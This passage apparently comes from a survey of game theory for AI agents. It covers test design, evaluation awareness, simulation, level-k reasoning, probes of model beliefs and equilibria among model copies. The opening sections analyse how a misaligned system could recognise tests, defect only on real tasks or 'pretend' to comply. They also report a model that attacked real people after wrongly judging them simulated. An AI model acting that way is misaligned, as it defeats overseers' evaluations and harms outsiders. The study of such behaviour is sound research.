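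If u is at least 1/1,001, the best d is 0. So a system that gets even a thousandth as much from honest work as from defecting never defects, because the risk of losing the deployment is too great. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) distinguishes two effects of testing. Tests **screen** out some misaligned systems and **discipline** the behavior of those that get through. If the evaluator can commit to a testing scheme in advance, it can make either effect as strong as it wants by running enough tests. Without commitment, testing helps only if the system has imperfect recall.

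The evaluator also has to notice every defection, and this may be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's pre-release tests, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Kovařík and colleagues add a third move, "pretend", which serves the system's own goals a little and looks exactly like complying. A misaligned system then always either defects or pretends, and no number of tests can reveal the pretending.

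### When an agent suspects a test

All of this assumes that the system cannot tell tests from real tasks. That assumption would fail if, for example, a model suspected in 90 percent of its tests that it was being tested.

That figure alone doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use. If the model also suspected a test in 90 percent of real tasks, its suspicion would carry no information, and the game above would be unchanged. The important measure is how much more often the model suspects a test during tests than during real tasks. The table applies Kovařík and colleagues' model to a misaligned system that gets nothing from complying.

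| What the system can tell | Chance that 1,000 tests catch it | Average defections in 10,000 real tasks, if deployed |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 63% | 10 |
| recognises 90% of tests and never mistakes a real task for a test | 63% | 100 |
| is certain about one real task in 1,000, and otherwise can't tell | 0% | 10 |
| everything | 0% | 10,000 |

A system that recognises 90 percent of the tests behaves as if the company had run only the 100 it does not recognise. It can therefore defect ten times as often, at the same risk, as a system that cannot tell tests from real tasks. A system that can identify a few real tasks with certainty need not take any risk, since it can defect only on those and comply whenever it is in doubt. Adding more tests would not catch it, because it would pass them too.

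A model might also notice a test and behave the same anyway. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance. It would make the system's information about the test irrelevant, and Anthropic asks Claude to behave this way. But Anthropic's audit found that in 43 percent of transcripts Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The audit examined the model's internal states as well as its words, since a model can register a suspicion without writing it down. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about whether the suspicion made behavior better or worse, or by how much.

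A small experiment suggests that awareness of being tested can make a model's behavior look better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting illicit shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment used only one task, and peralice calls the work tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint about what the user wanted, which the model could follow without acting strategically.

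Suspicion can also make behavior worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In replays, the model often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The system in Kovařík and colleagues' game behaves well when it suspects a test because it wants to be deployed, whereas Mythos 5 seems to have assumed that nothing it did in a suspected simulation could hurt anyone. Predicting the effect of suspicion therefore requires knowing what the agent is trying to achieve.

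### Agents that simulate one another

The other side in a deal may also run tests. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a saver, Alice, who can entrust $100,000 to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the system cooperates, each side earns $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without further information, Alice declines the deal.

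Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the system and learn what it will do, and the system can't react to being simulated. The game then has an equilibrium in which Bobble makes its system defect 7 percent of the time, and Alice simulates it five-sixths of the time and otherwise trusts it without simulating. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

If simulation cost half as much, Bobble would defect half as often, but Alice would not simulate more often. She simulates just often enough to make Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and her costs don't affect Bobble's payoffs. The equilibrium in which Alice walks away would also remain. In a zero-sum game, though, simulation benefits only the player who simulates, and in other games it can hurt both players if their cooperation depends on privacy.

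Two agents could also jointly watch a simulation of themselves. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, apply this to the prisoner's dilemma. With a single simulation, the agents still defect, because agents who have just watched a simulation know that they are real. Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1 percent, that the device does not start another simulation. The innermost pair then acts first, each pair further out sees everything that happened at the levels inside it, and only the real pair's choices count.

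No agent can now tell whether it is real or simulated. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that defects gains 1 if it is real, but the probability that it is real is 1 percent. If it is simulated, the pairs above it see the defection and also defect, so the real agent it is a copy of gets 1 instead of 2. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium.

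Kovarik and colleagues prove that this set-up is strategically equivalent to repeating the game forever, with the chance of another simulation as the discount factor. The set-up can also support unfair outcomes, such as one agent having to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations it has seen is a multiple of ten.

The arrangement works only if agents cannot distinguish a simulation from a real round, which is hard to ensure for models that look for signs of a test. It also takes computing power, since a refusal rate of 1 percent means an average of 99 simulated rounds for each real one. With these payoffs, though, cooperation remains an equilibrium at any refusal rate up to one half, and at one half the average falls to one simulated round.

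## How agents reason about other players

An agent usually can't run a copy of the other player before making a deal, so it has to work out what that player knows and will do. It infers what is hidden, predicts the other player's move and then chooses a reply.

Suppose again that the buyer values the bike at $70 or $50 with equal probability, and the buyer's agent writes that money is tight. If agents for $50 buyers write this 90 percent of the time and agents for $70 buyers 30 percent of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a $70 buyer from one half to

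(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 1/4.

The seller's agent then predicts that only a $70 buyer would accept an ask of $60. That ask now earns $7.50 on average, so the certain $10 from asking for $40 is better.

If an agent asks for $60 anyway, the price alone doesn't show whether it ignored the message, misjudged which prices buyers accept, or made a mistake in the comparison.

### Levels of reasoning

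Nash equilibrium assumes that every player correctly predicts the others' strategies. **Level-k reasoning** relaxes this assumption. A level-0 player ignores the others and makes a simple choice that the analyst must specify. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on.

The traveler's dilemma shows how this works. An airline loses two travelers' identical souvenirs and asks each traveler, separately, to claim a whole number of dollars from $2 to $5. If the claims match, the airline pays them. Otherwise it pays both travelers the lower claim, plus $2 for the one who made it and minus $2 for the other. These are one traveler's payoffs:

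| | Other claims $2 | Other claims $3 | Other claims $4 | Other claims $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim $2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Claim $3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Claim $4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Claim $5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

If a level-0 traveler claims the maximum, $5, the best response is $4, which earns $6, so level 1 claims $4. Level 2 undercuts that with $3, and level 3 claims $2. The best response to $2 is also $2, so every higher level claims $2. Both travelers claiming $2 is also the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each of them $2 when both could have had $5.

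A player does best by reasoning one level above the other player, so deeper reasoning doesn't necessarily earn more. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, claiming $4 against a level-0 player earns $6, while claiming $2 earns only $4.

In a **cognitive hierarchy**, each player expects the others to be a mixture of all lower levels. The usual version weights level k in proportion to τᵏ/k!, where τ is the average level. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 traveler expects level 0 with probability 0.4 and level 1 with probability 0.6. Claiming $4 then earns an average of 0.4 × $6 + 0.6 × $4 = $4.80, while claiming $3 earns $5, so the traveler claims $3. Players at every higher level also claim $3, because they expect enough high claims to make $2 a poor choice. A player who claims $3 may therefore be reasoning at a high level.

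The level assigned to a claim also depends on how level-0 travelers are assumed to choose. If they pick a claim at random, $2 earns $3.50 on average and $3 earns $3.25, so a level-1 traveler claims $2. Under a different assumption, the same claim counts as level 3.

### Estimating a model's level

*Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimated τ for 22 models in 13 one-shot games, each played 30 times. It used a cognitive hierarchy with noise, in which a player picks each move with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the move's expected payoff and λ measures how sharply the player responds to payoffs. Players at higher levels have a higher λ. Against a claim of $5, a traveler with λ = 1 would claim $4 about 53 percent of the time, $3 or $5 about 20 percent each, and $2 about 7 percent.

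The estimates varied greatly from game to game. These are for the basic version of three kinds of game:

| Model | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed-motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| Granite 3.1 3B | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.90 |

It's hard to call any of these scores the model's depth of reasoning. Telling a model to think step by step didn't reliably raise its score. With that prompt, Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in the competitive game but fell from 3.39 to 0.27 in the cooperative one. In the one game with human data, 17 models scored higher than the human players.

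Some of the variation may come from the games. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out that a game can reveal depth of reasoning only if each level makes a different move. Suppose two players must split ten coins and a level-0 player asks for six. Level 1 asks for the remaining four, and level 2 asks for six, just like level 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, every level above 0 defects. Jia and colleagues' formula can assign a higher level to a model that defects 30 times out of 30 than to one that defects 25 times, though neither has to think about the other player.

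*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) fitted both kinds of hierarchy to the choices of six models of the GPT-4o generation in 15 two-player games of 30 rounds each. When level-0 players were assumed to choose at random, the models' average levels in the level-k version ranged from 0.66 to 1.13. Adding the full record of earlier rounds to the prompt raised all six averages, including DeepSeek's, from 0.66 to 1.46. Letting a model discuss the game with an "adviser" of the same type lowered five of the six averages, perhaps because the models accepted suggestions too readily.

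The models' levels changed little from one opponent to another, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the measure is robust. But a good player would adjust its level to the opponent, at least once it has a record of the opponent's play. The opponents here were all near level 1, so the models had little to adapt to. The prompt also required the models to answer with only a number, so they could not write out any reasoning.

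### Players stuck at one level

In June 2026, Teo argued in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that models learn a fixed level of reasoning for each type of game during training and don't revise it during play. The evidence comes from one family of open models, Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

One of the two games was a beauty contest, in which each player chooses a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If a naive, level-0 player guesses 50, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 guess about 33, 22 and 15. People average about 37. Larger Qwen models mostly guessed lower up to 14 billion parameters, but the largest guessed 44.44 at every temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. That guess falls between levels 0 and 1, but it would count as level 2 if the naive guess were 100, because two-thirds of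 two-thirds of 100 is 44.44.

The other game was a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, four players received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing one cost the giver 0.6 but benefited the group as a whole. People start by contributing about half their tokens and give about 0.9 fewer each round. For Qwen models of every size, average contributions rose slightly over the rounds.

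In game theory, if everyone knows which round is last, players who care only about their own tokens should give nothing in that round and, by backward induction, nothing in any earlier one. Cooperation can survive if the end is uncertain. The 32B model did give 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end was uncertain. But when Teo's prompt made the final round explicit, it still gave its usual amount at all but one temperature. Whether the end was known did not affect how much the smaller models gave.

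Teo also asked the models how much they would give if the others gave a stated average. For each extra token from the others, the 32B model gave about 0.5 to 0.7 more, which is close to what people do. So the model could respond to a belief about the others when the prompt supplied one, but its contributions didn't fall over the rounds as people's do.

The "level-k" label fits the public goods game badly, because giving nothing is the dominant choice and every level above 0 should choose it. A model that gives steadily may be acting on a trained preference for cooperation, in which case giving in the last round isn't a mistake. The evidence better supports the finding that these models hardly used the round number.

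Stronger models do use it. The study of 38 games mentioned earlier tested 25 models and found that they switched to defection in the last round of a finite game. Teo accepts this and limits the claim to models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### Stronger models and longer chains

Zhang and Sarkar tested four newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, in games built to separate ten levels of reasoning. In one game, two players each request an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. Requesting exactly 2 less than the other player earns a bonus of 24, and exactly 1 less earns 8. A level-0 player requests 70. A level-1 player requests 68, which earns 92 against level 0. A level-2 player requests 66, and the requests keep falling until a level-10 player requests 50. In another game, the right move goes up and down as the level rises (20, 17, 14, 11, 18 and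 so on), so a model can't find it by repeatedly subtracting the same number.

In some trials the prompt described the opponent's level. In others the models saw only 30 of its past moves and had to infer the level. The table shows how often the four models made exactly the right move. For the trials with past moves, it uses the least noisy records.

| Game | Given the level | Inferring it from past moves |
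|---|---|---|
| Requests from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Five-player ring with jumping moves | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Splitting a sum by simultaneous demands | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the lowest value in every range in the middle column. Its steps were correct, but above level 4 it usually stopped one step early. For example, against a level-6 opponent, who requests 58, the right reply of 56 earns 80, while stopping early at 58, which matches the opponent, earns only 58.

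When the models had to infer the level from past moves, they often reasoned several steps too far against a level-0 opponent. At the other extreme, against an opponent whose most likely request was 52, they mostly requested 70, although 50 was scored as the correct answer. Requesting 70 may have been sensible because it guarantees 70. Requesting 50 earns 74 if the opponent requests exactly 52 and about 50 otherwise, so it earns more on average only if the opponent requests 52 more than five times in six, and the opponent's past moves were partly random.

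In these games, the models could find a best response and repeat that step many times. They were much worse at inferring what kind of player an opponent was from its behavior. They did better in trials where their written reasoning considered what the opponent expected of them. Developers can train models to reason this way, as He and colleagues do with Strat-Reasoner.

### Beliefs inside the model

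Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play*, looked for the failing step inside the models. They used three whose internals anyone can inspect, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and three kinds of game:

- **Repeated two-by-two games** against an opponent that picks A or B with fixed, unknown probabilities.
- **An enlarged Kuhn poker**, where three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
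- **The Chameleon**, where all players but one know a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and the group votes on who doesn't know it.

Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from language models' internal states just before the models moved. These internal states are the lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it reads a prompt, and a linear probe predicts a fact from a weighted sum of those numbers. The researchers tested the probes on new games and also asked the models about the same facts in words.

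The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five facts tested: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium, the opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. They were not more accurate for the secret word, where a cruder readout had to be used. A model's internal state can therefore contain more accurate information than its stated beliefs.

But the internal beliefs had faults of their own. Sobotka and colleagues call the shortfall between the hidden facts and the beliefs an agent forms about them the **observation-belief gap**, and it grew with the number of inference steps. They told the models that an opponent was one of two types and varied what identified the type:

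1. With one step, each type had a known strategy, so the model only had to match it to the opponent's past moves. Probes on the larger models were right more than 75 percent of the time.
2. With two steps, each type had one strategy for "blue" rounds and another for "red" rounds. Accuracy fell below 65 percent.
3. With three steps, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model first had to derive the equilibrium strategies. Accuracy levelled off or fell again, sometimes close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

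The tasks differ in more than length, so the extra steps don't fully explain the decline. The larger models chose the best response most often in the three-step task, even though their beliefs about the opponent's type were least accurate there. They may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without using its type.

The models' beliefs also drifted away from Bayes' rule over time. Suppose one type of opponent plays A with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.4. Each A should double the odds of the first type, so three in a row should move even odds to 8 to 1. Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones. For internal beliefs, this correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the two-by-two games and by the third turn in the other two games. Llama's updates started at about the right size in the two-by-two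 games and then became too small. It also retained the opponent's first and latest moves most clearly, so an opponent might be able to betray it in the middle of a game without being punished.

### From belief to action

The **belief-action gap** is the expected payoff an agent loses by not choosing the best reply to its own beliefs. Suppose a seller's agent believes there is a one-quarter chance that the buyer would pay up to $70, and it asks for $60. If it expects to make $7.50 at that price but could expect $10 from its best reply, the gap is $2.50.

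In the two-by-two games, best-responding to the belief that the probe decoded would have earned more than the model's own play about 95 percent of the time. That figure counts tiny gains as well as large ones, so the size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play achieved only 34 percent of the possible improvement over random play. Best-responding to its decoded belief would have achieved 96 percent of the remaining improvement.

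Sobotka and colleagues also tried to change the beliefs directly, by adding the probe's direction to a model's internal state. In about 70 percent of trials in the two-by-two games, this moved the model's choices toward those it would make if the new belief were true, where chance is 50 percent. For gpt-oss in poker, it did no better than chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves much more, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

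The models replied badly partly because they favoured the move labelled A. When A was the best response, they often chose it with probability above 0.9, but they chose B much less reliably when B was best. Relabelling the moves showed that the preference followed the letter rather than its position in the list.

The prompt for these games told the models to reply with a single letter. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, show how much reasoning first can help. Their agent, gpt-oss 20B, crossed a small text maze with a key and a locked door and no other players. Its average belief-action gap was 0.47 when it had to move at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned. Yet the probe's best guess of the agent's position was right only 13 percent of the time after reasoning, down from 35 percent. The agent's moves fitted its beliefs better even though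 the decoded beliefs had become vaguer. (These gaps are rough, because Okcu and colleagues had to estimate what the agent valued from its moves.)

### Beliefs in reasoning traces

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube followed a model's beliefs sentence by sentence in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (November 2026). A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played 250 games of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, 50 against each of five programs. One program always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, one copied the model's last move (tit for tat), and one cooperated until the model defected and then defected forever (grim). After each sentence of the model's reasoning, Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut the text off and asked the model which program it was facing and what it would do.

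Beliefs generally settled before actions. The model's belief about the program that always defects settled at a median of 29 percent of the way through its reasoning, and its belief about tit for tat at a median of 88 percent. Its choice of move settled at 98 percent. The order isn't universal. In Okcu and colleagues' maze, the preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning.

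Reasoning helped against four of the programs. For example, it raised the probability of the best move against the program that always cooperates from 0.27 to 0.83. But it lowered that probability against tit for tat from 0.71 to 0.35. In 95 percent of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended up misidentifying the program, it had identified it correctly earlier and then reasoned its way to a different answer.

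In these games, each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player 0. Each round had a 70 percent chance of leading to another. Once both sides are defecting, the model can't distinguish tit for tat from a program that always defects. If the model keeps defecting, it can expect 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 points from then on. If it switches to cooperating and the program is tit for tat, it gets 0 in the current round and 3 in each later round, for an average total of 0.7 × 3/0.3 = 7. If the program always defects, the model loses 1 point by trying cooperation once.

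The model should try cooperating whenever it thinks the probability that its opponent is playing tit for tat is above about 21 percent. More often, it concluded that the opponent always defects and kept that belief. A wrong belief did less damage when it led to the same move as the correct one. The model recognized the random program only 26 percent of the time, but its probability of making the best move was still 0.87, because defecting is best against random play.

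Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied one fairly small model against programs that never learned. They describe the model's beliefs as guiding its moves but not as their only cause, since a belief can come before an action without producing it.

### What a probe can show

A probe shows that information is present in a model's internal state, but not that the model uses it. The probe is trained on the right answers, so it might even be doing the inference itself. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained predictors as simple as the probes on the raw facts in the prompt. These predicted the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves, nearly as well as the probes did. They stayed near chance for the equilibrium and the opponent's type, so the models must have done some of the inference for those two.

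A failed probe is little evidence that a model lacks the information, because the model may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. The weak effect of changing internal states is also ambiguous. The models may hold accurate beliefs but act on them badly, or their choices may depend on a richer internal representation that the probe's direction only partly captures.

Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" to mean the most accurate information that a linear probe can decode, and don't claim that models believe things as people do. Game theorists can instead infer an agent's beliefs from its choices, much as they infer payoffs. If an agent's beliefs are whatever best explains its choices, its beliefs and actions can hardly diverge, so one might object that information that doesn't guide action isn't a belief. The payoff result holds under either definition, because the information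 was there when the model chose, and a simple calculation with it would have earned more.

Agents' stated beliefs are a separate measure of their reasoning and may lead to different conclusions. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), which scores agents at every decision, found that their stated beliefs were far from those of an equilibrium player and only weakly related to their moves. By contrast, the newer models in Zhang and Sarkar's study almost always made the move that fitted their stated belief when the prompt described the opponent's level.

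That difference is a reason not to apply the figures from small open models to the strongest agents of late 2026. Sobotka and colleagues found that the gap largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two moves but reopened with three. They could only compare that model's words and moves, since OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to its internal states. The first step, inferring what kind of player the other one is, is the weakness most likely to carry over to stronger agents, because Zhang and Sarkar's models still struggled with it after mastering the other two steps.

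## Which outcomes count as solutions

Once an analyst has written down the moves, payoffs and information of a game, some rule has to pick out the outcomes to expect. The usual rule is Nash equilibrium, and there is a short argument that capable agents will reach one. If all the agents could foresee an outcome that was not an equilibrium, at least one of them would gain by doing something else, and a capable agent would notice. The argument relies on five premises:

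1. Each agent has settled payoffs.
2. Each agent has correct beliefs about what the others will do.
3. Each agent can find and play a best response to its beliefs.
4. The agents choose independently, so if one changes its move, the others' moves stay the same.
5. If a game has several equilibria, something leads all the agents to the same one.

The experiments in the last few sections give reasons to doubt assumptions about the payoffs, beliefs and best responses of current models. Better models may fix much of that, but copies of the same model would still not be independent, and a game with several equilibria would still be ambiguous however well everyone reasons.

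### Learning to play an equilibrium

Agents that start with wrong beliefs may be able to learn to play an equilibrium. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that agents in an infinitely repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if they update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule, draw one guess about the opponent at random from those beliefs, and respond to that guess. For example, an agent that believes its opponent is 75 percent likely to be playing tit for tat will, three times in four, respond as if it were certain of this. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a similar theorem in 1993, but for players who always choose the exact best response, which language models don't.

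The proof requires that the agents' initial beliefs give some weight to what the others will really do, and that everyone see every move. Kang also excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, which have no equilibrium in definite moves. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated forever, for example, permanent defection and many cooperative arrangements are all equilibria.

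Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5 27B in five repeated games, and the results were consistent with it. But in each game the model played against itself, which is the case where it is most doubtful that the players choose independently.

### Quantities and bids

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, from April 2026, compares agents' behavior with the Nash prediction in two games. In the Cournot game described earlier, each agent earns 25 at the equilibrium quantity of 5 and about 28.1 if both produce 3.75. But either agent could then earn about 31.6 by alone raising its output to 5.625.

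The prompt gave the number of rounds, so backward induction predicts an output of 5 in every round, but both agents had cut output to 3.75 by round five. In round nine, one agent raised its output to 4.5. In the last round, an agent produced 5.25, the best response to 4.5.

These agents could evidently compute a best response, but they departed from the prediction because each reasonably thought that its rival might return a concession. The first cut, from 5 to 4, reduced the agent's payoff from 25 to 24, while every later round at 3.75 earned it about 3.1 more than the equilibrium would have. Backward induction rules out the cut only if the agent is sure that its rival will never reciprocate.

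The Nash prediction was more accurate when the agents differed. If one valued output much more than the other, both switched abruptly to playing best responses. In games with more players, the agents cooperated when they could see each player's quantity but became erratic when they saw only the total. This difference shouldn't affect a Nash player, because the total is enough to work out a best response. The agents' written reasoning was often about fairness, which is hard to judge from a total.

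In the other game, agents bid for network capacity. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, an agent that bids x while the other bids y earns 2x/(x + y) − x. In equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but earns 0.9. But when one agent bids 0.1, the other does best to bid about 0.35, which earns it about 1.2.

Over three runs of ten rounds each, the agents' bids fell nearly to the best joint outcome. But the prompt had told them to bid well below the Nash equilibrium, match low bids and punish exploitation. The experiment therefore shows that agents can carry out a cooperative plan, but it is little evidence that they would come up with one.

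### One round against a copy

In a one-round game, players have no chance to return a concession. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-round social dilemmas, as Nash equilibrium predicts, whether or not they write out their reasoning.

The results change when a model is told that it faces a copy of itself. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had 13 models play about 53,000 one-round games, telling each agent only that the others ran the same model. The agents couldn't communicate. In the two-player games, each agent received a payoff table with two to ten actions per player and gave a probability for each action. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the action labels so that a model that tended to pick the first option wouldn't seem to be coordinating.

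They scored the joint payoff on a scale where −1 is the worst possible outcome, 0 is a Nash equilibrium and 1 is the best outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, two copies that each cooperate with probability p get 1 + p each on average, so their score is p.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma. The other 11 were open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and most scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma.

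Agents can get a high score while playing a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two agents each get 1 if they pick the same one of two actions, and 0 otherwise. Both picking A is a Nash equilibrium. Both tossing a coin is another, but it earns them only a half on average. The benchmark sets 0 at the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike, which here is the coin toss, so two agents that both pick A score 1. In such games, a high score shows that the agents solved the problem of selecting among equilibria. A score above 0 counts against Nash equilibrium itself only in the prisoner's dilemma and the similar public goods game.

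Some models scored much worse than the equilibrium when the agents had to pick different actions. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 in these games, because copies of the same model kept choosing the same action. Sinishaw and colleagues also tested the open models in teams of two or three. With three actions to choose from, most models scored below 0 in nearly every type of game.

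### Copies think alike

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how alike copies are and compared them with people. They gave 16 models and a group of human subjects tasks such as naming a letter or a city. Some subjects only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching the answer of another subject of their kind, or for differing from it.

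| Share of pairs that gave the same answer | Copies of one model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for matching | 72% | 31% |
| Rewarded for differing | 27% | 4% |

For all 16 models, copies also gave more similar answers than people did when neither matching nor differing earned anything. So when copies need to do the same thing, selecting among equilibria is easier for them than game theorists usually assume. When they had to differ, the models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but two copies may think of the same obscure thing. Telling a model to list many answers and pick one at random helped copies differ. A higher temperature also helped, but it made matching harder, and people remained better at differing at every temperature tested.

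Ballestero and colleagues illustrate the loss with two firms that use agents to screen job applicants. If one agent studies CVs and the other studies reference letters, 73 percent of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both study the same documents, they make the same mistakes, and the share falls to 69 percent.

Anthropic has seen conformity in freer settings. When 30 agents running the same model began building a game simultaneously, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on one strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

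Two agents that always defect agree 100 percent of the time, and they are also playing a Nash equilibrium. Conformity can therefore be consistent with Nash equilibrium, but it undermines equilibria in which each player randomises separately, such as the one in which agents divide their jobs between two sites by chance. Conformity leads to cooperation only if an agent also believes that if it cooperated, its copy would too.

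### Choosing a prompt instead of a move

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to ordinary Nash equilibrium, each changing one assumption. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) introduced LLM-Nash games, which drop the assumption that a player can play any best response. Each player picks a prompt from a list. A language model turns the prompt and the player's information into probabilities over actions, and the actions determine the payoffs. Two prompts form an equilibrium if neither player can raise its expected payoff by switching to another prompt on its list. If the lists are finite and players can choose prompts at random, Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Gemp and colleagues' games, in which players choose a tone for their emails, have much the same structure.

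Zhu's example is rock-paper-scissors between players A and D, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Each has two prompts, which lead the model to play as follows:

| Prompt | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: exploit the opponent's most frequent move | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A: assume the opponent plays uniformly | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| D: randomise | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| D: counter the opponent's last move | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

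Zhu identifies "exploit" and "counter" as an equilibrium and gives A a payoff of about 0.075 there. That figure is wrong, because with these probabilities both players get exactly 0 whichever prompts they choose. All four pairs are therefore equilibria. The example still works, because players who could choose moves directly would not stay at "exploit" and "counter". A could earn 0.1 on average by always playing scissors, and D could earn 0.4 by doing the same, but neither has a prompt that always produces scissors.

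A limited choice of prompts can also help both players. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma one prompt makes the model cooperate 90 percent of the time and the only other prompt makes it cooperate 20 percent. Each player does better with the second prompt whatever the other does, so both choose it in equilibrium. Each then gets 1 + 2 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2, more than the 1 each would get if both could defect every time.

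The solution depends on which prompts are on the list, but anyone can write another. Adding "Play scissors" would break the equilibrium in Zhu's example, and most models can follow that instruction. The idea fits best where something limits the prompts, such as a company policy, or where the model can't do what the prompt asks. For example, models randomise too badly to play each move exactly a third of the time.

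### Expecting similar players to change too

A similarity equilibrium changes the assumption that players choose independently. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines it for symmetric games, in which all players have the same moves and payoffs. Suppose everyone plays the same strategy, and one player considers switching to another. That player believes each of the others will make the same switch with probability b and will otherwise keep the original strategy. The original strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no switch would raise the player's expected payoff under this belief.

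In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both agents cooperate and Row considers defecting. With probability b, Column defects too and Row gets 1. Otherwise Column still cooperates and Row gets 3. Row expects

b·1 + (1 − b)·3 = 3 − 2b.

Cooperating earns 2, so mutual cooperation is stable if b is at least 1/2. If both agents start out defecting, an agent that switches to cooperation expects 2b, while one that keeps defecting earns 1. Mutual defection is therefore stable only if b is at most 1/2.

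When b is 0, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players choose the best outcome they can reach by all doing the same thing. When b is between 0 and 1, some games have no similarity equilibrium, whereas every finite game has a Nash equilibrium.

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in this prisoner's dilemma, telling each that the other agent's decision-making was X percent similar to its own. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected ten answers at each value. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

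| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
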